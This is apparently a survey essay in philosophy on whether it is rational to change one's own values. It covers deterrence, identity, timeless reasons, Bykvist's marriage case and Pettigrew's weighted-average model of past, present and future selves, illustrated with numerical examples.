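Macintosh thinks whether a person survives a change of values depends on how the change happens. If someone wiped Christ's brain against his will and installed Strangelove's psychology, Christ would be gone. If Christ changed because he saw that the change would protect people, he would still be the same person, because his new values would have developed from the old ones by reasoning. Similarly, someone who believes one thing on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday, after seeing new evidence, is still the same thinker. On his account, a person is a psychology that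 updates itself rationally, and one that could never change would be a damaged person.

Macintosh is right that sameness of person doesn't require sameness of values, but rational updating is a strange test of identity. Much of Anne's change in becoming a mother might come from hormones, lack of sleep and months of holding a baby, and hardly anyone would conclude that she had become a different person. Macintosh does allow that a person can survive some irrationality and even psychosis, and he leaves the exact boundary to convention. But his test has more trouble with a chosen pill. Christ might decide, after careful reasoning, to take a pill that does to his brain exactly what the forced procedure would have done. If he survives one and not the other, his survival depends on who ordered the treatment, which seems to bear more on who is responsible for the result than on whether he is still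 the same person.

Macintosh's argument about deterrence may not require Christ to survive. Christ wants there to be less harm, and that can happen without him. In another of Macintosh's examples, a man with a contagious disease can save others only by burning his own body, and his wish to save them makes it rational for him to do so. The worry about identity matters mainly when the chooser's desire is about the chooser, such as a desire to own marbles or be rich.

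### What supports the new value afterwards?

On Macintosh's theory, a value gives someone reasons only while they have it. The leader's hatred of harm gave her a reason to become willing to retaliate, but once she has changed, she no longer has that unqualified hatred. In 2001, Macintosh takes up the question of what then justifies her willingness to retaliate.

He answers that the new value becomes the standard. She is justified in keeping it as long as no other value would serve its aims better, as she was with the old one. In ordinary cases a value easily meets this standard, since wanting something usually makes a person act to get it. The first value in the series needs no justification from an earlier one. If someone is born liking chocolate, getting chocolate already matters to them, and they may keep the liking unless losing it would get them more chocolate.

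This explains why the leader has no reason to change back. But it is a very weak justification, because almost any value would pass, including the desire to kill that Gandhi's pill would give him. Macintosh adds a condition that might exclude this desire. Values are permissible only if the person reached them from their first values by changes that didn't work against the values they had at each step. If someone slipped the pill into Gandhi's food, the desire would fail this condition. Yet if his old values stopped giving him reasons once they were gone, it is unclear why he should then care how he lost them.

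Macintosh notices the difficulty. In a footnote, he suggests that someone who has acquired a value in the wrong way should perhaps keep acting on the last value they held rationally. He then asks what this would mean for the desires people naturally acquire as they mature, and leaves the question open. Anne's wants as a mother could raise the same question. They might frustrate her present wish to travel, and it would be bizarre to tell her, once she has a child, that rationally she should still be travelling.

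The weakness is clearest if deterrence fails. The enemy has attacked despite the 99% chance that he wouldn't, and retaliating would double the harm for no benefit. The leader now wants to retaliate and doesn't regret having become someone who does. Her earlier reasoning explains why the risk was worth running, but it doesn't show that the second 50 units of harm would achieve anything. Macintosh thinks reasons come only from what people want, so for him no further question remains. If we think the victims' suffering gives her a reason not to retaliate regardless of what she now wants, we should say that she rationally acquired a value she would be wrong to act on.

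### Gauthier's alternative

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to get the benefits of cooperation and deterrence without any change in values. As Macintosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier reasoned that because forming the intention serves the agent's ends, it is rational to form it and, in his original theory, to carry it out. The player in the prisoner's dilemma still cares only about her score, but she becomes disposed to return cooperation, and so settles for 2 when she could have had 3. The leader can likewise go on hating all harm, which is an attractive feature of the theory. But when the time comes to act, both must act against what they want.

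Macintosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that the disposition won't last. Once the other player has cooperated, the first player no longer benefits from having it. She still cares only about her score, so the best disposition for her to have now is one that lets her defect. The other player can foresee this and won't cooperate in the first place. If she had instead changed her values to rate returning cooperation at an extra 2, cooperating would be worth 2 + 2 = 4 to her and defecting 3, so she would have no reason to go back. Macintosh's *Preference's Progress* (1991) makes the related argument that a disposition to hold back from maximising can't form part of a coherent set of preferences.

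Gauthier suggested to Macintosh in correspondence that a person who would go back on her commitments never had the most advantageous disposition. Macintosh agrees, but thinks that something has to keep the disposition in place, and that unchanged desires can't. This is a fair point about someone who reconsiders at every stage. But real people can keep their word out of habit, without reconsidering whenever breaking it would benefit them, and for them Gauthier's solution may be stable enough.

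Gauthier later gave up the part of his theory that covered threats. By 1994 he held that an intention is rational only if the person expects carrying it out to leave them better off than if they had never formed it. Returning cooperation passes this test, since 2 is better than the 1 from mutual defection. Retaliating fails, because it brings the harm to 100, compared with 50 from an attack without retaliation. Macintosh objects that the test also forbids some good bets. Suppose another player will cooperate first with 80% probability if you guarantee that you will cooperate whatever she does. With the scores above, accepting is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, compared with 1 for mutual defection. But one time in five you would have to cooperate with someone who had just defected, so Gauthier's later theory rules the intention out, as he acknowledged.

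### Schmidtz on finding something to live for

So far, a change of values has been worthwhile because of how it affects other people. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) thinks people also have reasons to acquire new ends for the sake of their own motivation. In his example, a teenager named Kate has no idea what she wants to do and badly wants to settle on something. She decides to become a surgeon, and in time she values the work for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her goal of settling on something a *maieutic* end, after the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring other ends.

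Schmidtz distinguishes the reasons for choosing an end from the reasons for pursuing it. Someone might cultivate a love of writing because universities hire people who love to write, and still want to write after retiring. If Kate had gone into surgery only for prestige, she would lose her reason to continue when she stopped caring about prestige. But when she stops looking for a career because she has found one, she has achieved her earlier goal. Schmidtz compares such starting points to launching pads, which are meant to be left behind.

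This account explains how a new value can outlive the old one more satisfyingly than Macintosh's does, but it covers fewer cases. It fits Kate, whose new end fulfils her old one, but not the leader who retaliates after a failed threat, because she is acting directly against the value that led her to change.

Schmidtz's argument extends to survival. Macintosh retells the example of someone who wants only to stay alive, gets bored, and becomes careless about predators. If this person came to want to raise children, they would have a reason to be careful, since children need living parents. They might die to save a child, against their original desire, but the change could still improve their overall chances of survival. Macintosh replies that the change helps only because the person is irrational, since someone who wants above all to live already has every reason to watch out for predators.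 He grants that Schmidtz is describing people as they really are.

Macintosh's reply assumes that the wish to live stays strong while the person fails to act on it. Schmidtz claims that the wish itself weakens when the person has nothing to live *for*. On that view, acquiring a further end is more a way of sustaining the wish than of correcting a failure to act on it, so even a perfectly rational creature with a human will to live might need to do it.

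### When a change of values pays

Even on Macintosh's theory, people should usually keep their values. If the only effect of wanting something is that you try to get it, giving up the want makes you less likely to get it. But sometimes a want has no effect. Macintosh imagines someone who loves collecting peaches until peaches go extinct and the last of the collection rots. That person is free to take up philosophy instead, though the old want doesn't require it.

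A want can require its own removal only if something besides the person's ordinary efforts depends on it. Usually, other people respond to what the person values and can tell if the person is pretending. The leader could keep her hatred of harm unchanged if she could bluff, or if she had a machine that would retaliate automatically and the enemy knew about it. The other main source of cases is the kind of human weakness that Schmidtz describes.

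This is why the theory doesn't help the woman who cares about woodland when she is young and concerts when she is old. If her young self came to love concerts, an old self who cared only about concerts wouldn't plant any more trees in response. The old self could come to love woodland, but the young self would already have acted, so the change wouldn't get the old self any more concerts.

Anne is in a similar position, because in her choice as we have described it, nobody is responding to what she wants. Suppose instead that she cares most about staying with John, and that he would leave a partner who didn't sincerely want a child. If he could tell she was pretending, then under Macintosh's rule she should come to want a child by whatever means she could. Her reason would be to avoid losing John, and it would be just as strong if she expected to be a discontented mother. Without John's ultimatum,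 her wish to travel gives her a reason to keep that wish.

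## Do the values one expects to have count now?

Under MacIntosh's rule, what Anne would want as a mother counts only if she already cares about it. Thomas Nagel thought it irrational to ignore one's later reasons. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he argued that reasons are timeless, so if Anne will have a reason to do something in ten years, she already has a reason to help make it possible.

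Nagel attacked the theory that only present desires give people reasons. MacIntosh, who defends that theory, lists three consequences that Nagel found absurd. Suppose, for example, that Anne will want a settled life by age forty, whatever she chooses now, but doesn't yet care about this.

- She may have a reason to prepare for something that she will later have a reason not to do, such as paying now for a long trip at forty.
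- She may have no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want, such as saving for a house.
- She may have a reason to do something that she will later have a reason to undo, such as selling land she will want to buy back and build on.

The second consequence is the hardest to accept, because someone who knows she will want a house and sees no reason at all to save for one seems to be missing something. The third is easier to accept, because it also describes Fernando, who would be signing away money that he expects to want back, and few people would call him absurd.

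### How timeless reasons work

On Nagel's theory, reasons come from the goodness of states of affairs, which doesn't depend on who considers them or when. Suppose Anne will have a bad headache on Tuesday. It would be good for the headache to stop, so on Tuesday she will have a reason to take an aspirin. Relief on Tuesday is just as good when considered on Monday, so on Monday she has a reason to buy the aspirin, even if she doesn't yet care how she will feel. Desires matter only indirectly, by affecting which states would be good.

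Because of this, Nagel doesn't have to count every later want. After taking the pill, Gandhi would want to kill people, but Nagel can deny that this desire would make the killings good. For the same reason, timelessness doesn't fully settle Anne's choice. If she will have a reason at forty to live quietly, she has one now, but she still needs to know whether wanting a quiet life is enough to make it good, and how good it would be compared with her travels.

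MacIntosh argues that timeless reasons conflict for a leader who can deter an attack only by coming to want to retaliate. Under Nagel's theory, she should acquire this want because there will probably be less harm if she does. But the want is also irrational under the theory, because she would be wanting something bad. MacIntosh concludes that the theory implies two incompatible tests for the act of forming the want.

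This objection seems to fail because the two verdicts concern different things. Acquiring the want is rational because of its effects, even though the want itself is irrational because of its object.

### If reasons depend on persons, why not on times?

Nagel's reasons are impersonal as well as timeless, so Anne's headache also gives John a reason to fetch the aspirin. Many people who believe in prudence hold a weaker view, that rationality requires Anne to care about her own headache next week but doesn't require her to care about a stranger's.

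Parfit's attack on the self-interest theory applies to believers in prudence. Someone deciding what to do asks "What should I do now?", which refers to both a person and a time. Parfit argues that if a reason can apply to Anne without applying to a stranger, it can also apply to Anne at forty without applying to her today. Nagel can answer that reasons aren't relative to persons or times, and someone who counts only present desires can answer that they are relative to both. A believer in prudence has to explain why reasons are relative to persons but not to times.

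The natural explanation is that Anne at forty is the same person as Anne today, while the stranger is someone else. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, replies that this doesn't tell us when a person should respond to a reason. His birthday in ten years will be his own, but that is no reason to celebrate it today. The comparison isn't perfect, since celebrating early would do nothing for the later birthday, whereas buying aspirin today would help on Tuesday. But Shemmer is right that "this reason will be mine" doesn't imply "this reason counts now" without a further premise.

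### Two rankings at once

MacIntosh used the films and the house to argue that nobody can maximise on two opposed rankings at once. In his reply to Nagel, he adds that nobody is ever rationally required to try, since on his theory values give a person reasons only while he or she holds them. Even if a change of values is an inevitable part of growing older, the person should act on the old values now and on the new ones later.

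Foreseen values still matter on his theory, but as facts to plan around. A writer who isn't hungry may buy food so that hunger won't interrupt the evening's work. In another of his examples, someone prefers a demanding career to a moderately demanding one, and either to temporary jobs. They also expect to develop a strong desire for children, which would probably ruin the demanding career. Suppose they rate the three options 10, 7 and 1. With children, they would have a 30% chance of keeping up the demanding career and a 90% chance of keeping up the moderate one, and they would take temporary jobs if they failed. Training for the demanding career then has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7, and training for the moderate one has an expected value of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4, so they should train for the moderate one. This choice makes room for children, although the calculation treats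 the future desire for them only as an obstacle to a career.

That is sensible advice, but it doesn't answer Nagel's complaint. If Anne's later desire for a house won't affect anything she wants now, MacIntosh still gives her no reason to save. Nagel also rejects the assumption that her later values can't give her reasons yet.

Weighing the two rankings avoids the problem of maximising on both. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, combines the strengths of a person's preferences at different times into a single "timeless" ranking, which may not match their preferences at any particular time. He sets aside the question of whether a rational person *must* give weight to both rankings, because he is analysing prudence, not arguing that everyone has to be prudent.

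### The careless hiker

Shemmer imagines being a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock along the edge of a cliff without a rope. If he falls, he may be disabled and spend the rest of his life cursing his younger self. He knows this and doesn't care. Does he have a reason to be more careful?

Parfit raised a similar question about future agony in *On What Matters* (2011). He thought everyone has a reason now to avoid agony later, and that theories that base reasons on desires can't explain this, because a person might have no present desire to avoid it.

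The philosopher David Sobel tried to explain it by letting later desires count. On his principle, if someone will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to make getting it easier. The hiker will want to be free of pain, so he has a reason to use a rope today. Sobel compares this principle to the principle that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the necessary means. He thinks both direct a person's existing concerns to the right actions without adding new concerns.

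Shemmer thinks this argument is circular. Sobel defends the principle by saying that people who follow it serve their own concerns, but the dispute is over whether a person's later concerns should guide them now. The principle also seems to demand too much. Suppose Shemmer will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live to accumulate wealth. He doesn't think such a life is wrong, but he sees nothing attractive in it now. If Sobel is right, Shemmer already has a reason to put time and effort into making his later self rich.

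Shemmer's own account, Future Looking Subjectivism, holds that present desires are the only basic source of reasons. He argues that people are still sometimes justified in treating future reasons as though they had authority now. This is partly because people are often wrong about what they currently care about, and partly because they can have reasons to adopt stable policies towards the future, which stop such mistakes from deciding what they do.

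A hiker might think, for example, that he cares only about feeling free on the cliff, when he also cares about being able to hike for another forty years. If excitement tends to keep him from noticing this, he has a reason to adopt a policy of always using a rope. He should then follow it even on days when the thought of an injury doesn't bother him. People's concerns differ, so some have more reason than others to adopt such a policy, and future reasons have more authority for those people.

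This fits how people treat their futures better than Sobel's principle does. It also shows that someone who bases all reasons on present desires needn't approve of every reckless choice. But a hiker might understand himself perfectly and have no present concern that a rope would serve. Shemmer's account seems to leave him with no reason to use one. Anyone who agrees with Parfit about agony will think this hiker has a reason too.

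### The marriage case

The hiker will later want to be free of pain whichever values he chooses to acquire. Anne's choice is harder because it affects what she will later want. Each of her possible lives would contain different preferences, so Bricker's method would give a different timeless ranking for each.

Krister Bykvist discusses an example of this problem in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). You are deciding whether to marry, and you know that you will prefer being single if you marry and prefer being married if you stay single. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), Bykvist suggests that this could happen if marriage gave you perfectionist ideals that your own marriage failed to meet, while staying single left you with less exacting standards.

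Suppose your attitudes would be as follows, with positive numbers for liking a life, negative numbers for disliking it and 0 for indifference:

| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| **If you marry** | −2 | 0 |
| **If you stay single** | 8 | 6 |

You can't satisfy your later preference between the two lives, because whichever you choose, you will prefer the other. Bykvist proposes comparing how you would feel about each life while leading it. You would rate married life at −2 if you were married and single life at 6 if you were single, so you should stay single, even though you will then wish you were married. As a single person you would rate the idea of marriage at 8, but that doesn't make marriage any better for you, because you would no longer feel that way if you married.

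His argument starts from two principles that look plausible. One is that a life is good for you if and only if you would like it while leading it. The other, which he calls Dominance, is that one life is better for you than another if you would prefer it whichever of the two you led. These principles conflict if we change the first row of the table so that a married person is indifferent to married life and rates single life at −2. You would now prefer marriage whether you married or not, so by Dominance marriage is better for you. But by the first principle, married life isn't good for you and single life is. A life that isn't good for you can't be better for you than one that is, so we have to give up one of the principles.

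Bykvist gives up Dominance. He points to a case with two possible lives. If you led the first, you would dislike both at −20, and if you led the second, you would like both at 20. Either way you would have no preference between them, but the second life is clearly better for you. The example shows that we can't judge lives only by which one a person would prefer, though it doesn't yet show that such preferences count for nothing.

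Bykvist also considers the suggestion that we should judge a choice by the preferences we will actually have. He describes someone choosing between teaching philosophy in Oxford and playing the folk fiddle in Sweden, who would come to prefer whichever life they chose. The life they chose would then be the better one, so they would have to know what they were going to do before they could work out what they should do. Comparing how much they would like each life while leading it gives an answer that doesn't depend on which they choose.

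If the ratings in Anne's table share a scale, the two lives tie, since she would rate either one at 2 while leading it. The risk that her travel plans will fail would break the tie in favour of settling down.

Bykvist's theory is about what is good for a person, though, and it leaves open how much that should matter. Someone who thinks marriage is sacred might marry even if they accept that they would be happier single. The theory would also favour a drug that made you love whatever life you had.

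### McKerlie's doubts about regret

McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, agrees that prudence favours creating the later self with the higher level of well-being. But he questions Bykvist's view of cases where both possible selves would prefer marriage. Bykvist finds it obvious that, in such cases, you should stay single if you would hate being married and love being single. McKerlie suggests that this view might rest on the belief that preferences between lives have no weight at all against how much someone likes the life they lead.

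He also describes a person who is satisfied with their career but deeply regrets never having written a book that did justice to their best ideas. This regret seems to make their life worse. One way to include it is to take the person's rating of their own life and subtract the amount by which they rate the alternative higher. In the table, the single person rates their own life at 6 and marriage at 8, so single life would be worth 6 − 2 = 4, which is still better than marriage. But if they rated marriage at 20, single life would be worth 6 − 14 = −8, and they should marry.

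Bykvist thinks this gives regret too much influence. A life you strongly like would count as bad for you just because you could imagine a blissful alternative, even one nobody could bring about. His more important reply is that the 6 already includes the regret. It measures how you feel about your life as a whole, including any time you spend wishing it were different, so subtracting the regret would count it twice.

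McKerlie also suggests that an unsatisfied preference might be bad for someone even if they feel no regret. Bykvist answers that "the absence of a good does not make a bad," so missing out on a better life doesn't make the life you have bad.

The double-counting reply seems right if people have a settled attitude to their life as a whole, but that is a large assumption. Someone might love their work on most days, mourn the unwritten book on others and have no overall verdict. Bykvist avoids this difficulty in his model by assuming that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life.

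### Wanting things for another time

Bykvist later applied the same idea to periods of a single life, so that only your attitudes during a period determine how good that period is for you. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, objects with Nagel's example of a person who loves adventure when young and quiet when old. Suppose the young self rates the adventurous years at 10 and the quiet years at −5, while the old self rates them at −3 and 7. Bykvist would count only the 10 and the 7.

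Moreno thinks that whether we can ignore the −5 depends on what it represents. Someone who loves grapes now and will dislike them later probably doesn't care whether their older self has any. They only want some now, so there is no real conflict. But the young adventurer might mind that their life will end quietly. That desire concerns something that will actually happen, and Moreno thinks it would be arbitrary to ignore it. The married life that a single person longs for never happens, so this objection doesn't directly affect Bykvist's answer to the marriage case.

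She separates how well off a person is during a period from how good that period is for them. The young adventurer rates youth 10 and old age −5, and so is well off to degree 5 in youth. The young self rates the youthful years 10 and the old self rates them −3, so those years are good for the adventurer to degree 7. Old age scores 4 on the first measure and 2 on the second, so the whole life totals 9 on both.

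It is odd to say that someone is less well off at twenty because of how they will live at seventy, especially if they don't know it yet. But Moreno's argument does show that we can't dismiss a desire just because it concerns another time. The parent who buys life insurance has such a desire.

### Do past desires have a claim?

If a young person's desires about old age matter, they might still matter after the person has lost them. Bricker imagines a man who has spent his life trying to write a masterpiece and win posthumous fame. Just as he finishes the book, he falls fatally ill. His last act will be either to send it to a publisher or to leave it where nobody will find it. He then calmly decides that he no longer cares about fame and would prefer not to publish.

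Some past desires are easy to dismiss because they were conditional on lasting. Someone who plans to have dessert usually wants it only if they will still want it after the main course. If they are full by then, skipping dessert doesn't frustrate their earlier desire. The author's ambition didn't depend on lasting in this way. Bricker thinks the young author would have said "definitely not!" if asked whether to leave the decision to an older self who had changed.

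Bricker's theory of prudence counts desires from the whole of a life, so an author deciding whether to publish should give his old ambition some weight. Bricker also describes a version that counts only desires from the moment of choice onward, and on that version it is clearly prudent not to publish.

Parfit doubted that past desires give people reasons, even when those desires weren't conditional on lasting. Someone might want for years to become a poet, and want this even if they later lose interest in poetry. Once they have lost all interest, telling them to start writing it seems absurd. Parfit used this against the self-interest theory. If the timing of a desire doesn't matter, past desires should count too. If past desires don't count, timing does matter, and the theorist can't appeal to neutrality between times to explain why future desires must count.

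Shemmer raises a similar objection against Sobel. Suppose two years ago Shemmer wanted to dig a ditch to protect his house from floods, and a hurricane has since destroyed the house. He has no reason to dig now. This example is weaker than Parfit's, because the ditch was only a means to saving the house. Sobel himself worries that a childhood wish to become a fireman might give an adult a reason to join the fire brigade. He replies that we could count only desires about the time when a person has them, which would exclude the child's wish. But Shemmer points out that this would also exclude a present desire to go dancing tonight.

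Dale Dorsey's work on prudence and past selves somewhat supports the other side. Moreno cites his 2018 article for an argument like her own about benefits that later events confer on past selves. If such benefits are possible, publishing the book could make the author's earlier years go better for him, even though it couldn't change how those years felt.

The author's case also differs from the poet's in ways that make his old desire harder to dismiss. The poet would have to spend years on work that no longer interests them, while the author only has to send off a manuscript. The author has given most of his life to the book, and his earlier self can't do anything more to get it published. But he may have come to think that fame was never worth wanting. He would then see his old desire as a mistake, which is a better reason to disregard it than its age.

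## Weighing past, present and future selves together

The theories considered so far mostly differ over which of Anne's selves to leave out. Pettigrew leaves none of them out automatically. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he treats a person as a group of selves at different times. The present self decides on behalf of the group, as a chair might act for a committee whose members disagree.

On this aggregate utility view, Anne should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. For an act *a* in a state of the world *s*, her decision-making utility is

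U(*a* and *s*) = α<sub>1</sub> × U<sub>1</sub>(*a* and *s*) + α<sub>2</sub> × U<sub>2</sub>(*a* and *s*) + … + α<sub>n</sub> × U<sub>n</sub>(*a* and *s*),

where U<sub>1</sub> to U<sub>n</sub> are the utilities she has at successive times in that state. The weights α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>n</sub> are never negative and add up to 1. She then calculates expected utility as usual and picks the act with the highest total.

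The person deciding uses only her present probabilities. Pettigrew thinks her other selves can't complain about this, because they want true beliefs too and her present beliefs are her best attempt at them. They could complain if she used only her present utilities, since they don't all want what she wants.

### Anne's total

Suppose Anne gives her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and the mother she would become 0.3. With the ratings in her original table, the sums are:

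| | Settling down | Travelling |
|---|---|---|
| Past Anne | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Present Anne | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Anne as a mother | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| **Total** | **1.4** | **1.6** |

She should travel if she can be sure her plans will work out. If they have only a 75% chance, travelling is worth 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2, and she should settle down.

Leaving that risk aside, suppose Anne isn't sure what kind of mother she would be. She might rate the settled life at 2, as before, or she might love it and rate it at 5. If these are equally likely, each possible mother gets half of the 0.3 weight. Settling down is then worth 0.2 + 0.6 + (0.15 × 2) + (0.15 × 5) = 1.85. Both possible mothers rate travelling at 1, so its value stays at 1.6, and Anne should have the child.

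A possible self with 15% of the weight has changed the verdict, although the present self has 60%. On the present-preference view, this couldn't happen however much the mother loved her life. It seems reasonable for great later happiness to count for something, but a drug that created a strong enough craving could change the verdict in the same way.

### Why average utilities?

Anne could instead let her three selves vote. Settling down would win because two of them rank it first, but it would win by the same margin if those two barely cared and the third longed to travel. Pettigrew makes this point with two groups of three voters. In both, the first and third voters prefer option A and the second prefers B.

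| | Ratings of A | Average | Ratings of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 10, 4, 7 | 7 | 1, 5, 3 | 3 |
| Second group | 5, 1, 6 | 4 | 4, 10, 4 | 6 |

Any method that looks only at rankings must give both groups the same answer, although A has much more support in the first group and B has more in the second. The economist Kenneth Arrow also proved that no such method can meet three conditions he thought any reasonable method should meet. Pettigrew rejects one of these conditions, so he considers it a more serious problem that rankings leave out how strong the preferences are.

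Pettigrew also averages utilities before calculating expected utilities. In his example, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which could be a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura would rate the biopic at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni would rate them the other way round. Each is 75% confident that it is the kind of film they like. So each expects 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 from going, and both would rather go than stay at home, which they rate at 0. But the average of their ratings is −1 whichever film it is, so averaging utilities first favours staying at home. They agree about going only because they expect different films. He thinks a group should combine its members' reasons rather than adopt a conclusion they reached for conflicting reasons.

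The philosopher Matthias Hild pointed out a difficulty with this. If the pair describe the outcome only as "seeing *Washington*", the average is 1, but if they also say which kind of film it is, the average is −1. Pettigrew replies that a chooser's description of each outcome should include everything that any of their selves will ever care about. For Anne, this might include whether her child is shy or outgoing. This solves the problem in principle, but nobody can list everything that their later selves will care about, so a real chooser can't rule out that one more detail would change the answer.

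Pettigrew defends averaging over other ways of combining numbers with the principle that a compromise should lie no further from the members' own attitudes than it has to. Anne's ratings can be plotted as points, with her rating of settling down as the first coordinate. Her past self and the mother are at (2, 1), and her present self is at (1, 2). A compromise at (1, 1) is a distance of 1 from both points, but (1.5, 1.5) is closer to both, at about 0.7. Likewise, for any proposal off the straight line between the two points, some other proposal is closer to every self. This is never true of a proposal on the line, and the proposals on the line are exactly the weighted averages.

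The argument doesn't determine which point on the line to choose. Present Anne's own ratings are at one end, where her present self has a weight of 1 and the others 0, so someone who thinks that only present values count can accept all the mathematics. Pettigrew objects that this weighting would make the present self a dictator, who would never let Anne break free of her current values unless doing so served them. This is the charge of confinement again, and the case for averaging doesn't strengthen it.

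### The mother who may never exist

Anne's first calculation included the mother's rating of travelling, but if Anne travels, she will never be that mother. In Pettigrew's own formula, an option's score depends only on the selves who would exist if Anne chose it.

He illustrates this with Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a conservation job. She now rates police work at 3 and conservation work at 5, but as an officer she would rate police work at 10. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self a weight of α, joining the police is worth 3α + 10(1 − α). The conservation job is worth 5, because her values wouldn't change if she took it. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7. The calculation doesn't use the rating of 1 that she would give conservation work as an officer.

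A rating of 10 seems too generous, since police work was supposed to suit her later self only *very slightly* better than conservation suits her now. If we use 5.5 instead, she should join only if her present self has less than a fifth of the weight.

This way of counting changes the result for Anne. If she travels and keeps her taste for it, her later self will rate travelling at 2, so travelling scores (0.1 × 1) + (0.6 × 2) + (0.3 × 2) = 1.9. Settling down still scores 1.4 with one possible mother and 1.85 with two. Travelling now scores higher in both cases, and for settling down to win, the happier mother would have to rate the settled life above about 5.3 rather than 5.

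Pettigrew's method seems better than the first one. If Anne travels, she will have no later self who is a mother and wishes she hadn't travelled. If all the weight goes to the later selves, the method also gives Bykvist's answer in the marriage case, which is to stay single.

The drawback is that Anne has to know more than which life each later self would prefer. She also has to compare how highly the mother would rate the settled life with how highly the traveller would rate travelling.

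### Putting different selves on one scale

We can measure one self's utilities by looking at the risks it would take. Suppose Anne gives her worst outcome a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between a quiet weekend and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the weekend has a utility of 0.7. But the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, so we can't use these numbers to compare her utilities with another self's. Isaacs objects that averaging therefore needs a richer notion of utility than decision theory ordinarily uses.

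If the same selves existed whatever Anne chose, their scales would only need units of the same size. Adding 2 to all the mother's ratings would then add 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to both options' scores and leave their order unchanged. But under Pettigrew's method, the mother rates only the settled life, so the change would raise the score for settling down from 1.4 to 2.0, above travelling's 1.9. The scales must therefore have the same zero as well as the same unit.

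One proposal is to set the utility of every self's worst outcome at 0 and of its best at 1. Pettigrew objects that people could then raise the utility of a lemon ice cream just by imagining a more horrible worst outcome.

Another way to put a person's past and present values on a common scale is to find two things that she values exactly as much as before. Aneri might say that chocolate and vanilla ice cream mean the same to her after she joins the police. But the outcomes she is valuing include her career, and she now values eating chocolate ice cream *as a police officer* more than she used to. The difference it makes to her whether she gets chocolate or vanilla hasn't changed, so the example gives the two scales a common unit but not a common zero.

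Pettigrew's solution is to ask a later self to compare how much an option's value has changed with a difference in value that it remembers. Once she is a mother, Anne might judge that settling down has risen in value for her by as much as she used to value travelling above it. On her old scale, that difference was 2 − 1 = 1, so settling down has risen from 1 to 2. If she also judges that travelling has lost the same amount, it has fallen from 2 to 1. These judgements put the mother's ratings on present Anne's scale.

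People do make such judgements, at least roughly, so the objection that the comparison is meaningless seems too strong. Using the comparison is harder, because Anne has to decide before her future self as a mother exists to make it. She can assign probabilities to the ratings she might come to have, as Pettigrew recommends, though how she could know them is a further question.

Anne's past ratings are also uncertain. She may remember that she longed for a family at twenty-five without remembering how strongly. If she thinks her past self rated settling down at either 2 or 4, with equal probability, she can use the average, 3, as her estimate of what that one self wanted. This raises the total for settling down by just 0.1. It would be a more serious problem if her errors all went in one direction, and they might, because someone who has lost interest in a thing may well underestimate how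 much they used to want it.

### Debts to past selves

Pettigrew finds few strict rules for setting the weights. He offers considerations that a person might reasonably use, all based on connections between the present self and past and future selves.

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that what someone used to want should have no weight. Pettigrew challenges this view with the example of Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she stopped caring about music, and she now wants to be a physicist. On the same day, friends ask her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics, which she wouldn't have got without that work.

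Pettigrew compares Blandine with Roshni, whose late grandmother put aside her own interests to educate her and hoped that she would go to university. Roshni is leaning slightly against going. She could sensibly let her grandmother's wish change her decision, and Pettigrew thinks she may even be obliged to give it some weight. He draws the same conclusion for Blandine. A person who justly benefits from their past selves' sacrifices is obliged to give some weight to what those selves wanted, and more if the sacrifices were greater.

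This is a better reason for honouring a past desire than the mere fact that someone once had it. It would explain why Anne might give some weight to a past self who worked long hours to save for a family, and none to a past self who only daydreamed about having a family.

But Pettigrew's definition of a sacrifice creates a problem. To prevent people from creating obligations through calculated favours, he says that an act isn't a sacrifice if the person did it to get something back. Someone who practises for years to become a musician does want something back, namely a later self who plays music, so the practice looks like an investment. Pettigrew avoids this by supposing that young Blandine worked so that her later self would be in a strong position to choose. But then her later self seems to respect the sacrifice as well by choosing physics as by choosing music. So the principle has the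 least force when the past self cared most about what would happen later.

### Closer and more distant selves

Connectedness is the degree to which two selves at different times share memories, beliefs, character and values. Parfit thought weaker connectedness could justify caring less about the distant future, and Pettigrew agrees. On this account, a person can give less weight to a self thirty years away because they have less in common with it, not because of the time between them.

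The risk of dying before a later benefit arrives explains only a little of people's bias towards the near future. Suppose someone's enjoyment of chocolate is proportional to the amount, and they would rather have one block today than two next week. If the risk of death were the only reason for this preference, they would have to think they had at least a 50% chance of dying within the week.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that discounting by connectedness leaves a person open to exploitation. As Pettigrew explains the objection, many memories and moods fade within hours while others last for years, so connectedness falls steeply at first and then levels off. Suppose you give a weight of 1 to today's self, 0.5 to tomorrow's, 0.2 to your self in thirty days and 0.19 to your self in thirty-one. You would now rather have three blocks of chocolate in thirty-one days (3 × 0.19 = 0.57) than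 two in thirty (2 × 0.2 = 0.4). When the thirtieth day comes, you would rather have two at once (2 × 1 = 2) than three the next day (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). Someone could charge you a small fee now to switch to the three blocks and another on the thirtieth day to switch back, so you would have paid twice to get the two blocks you could have had for free.

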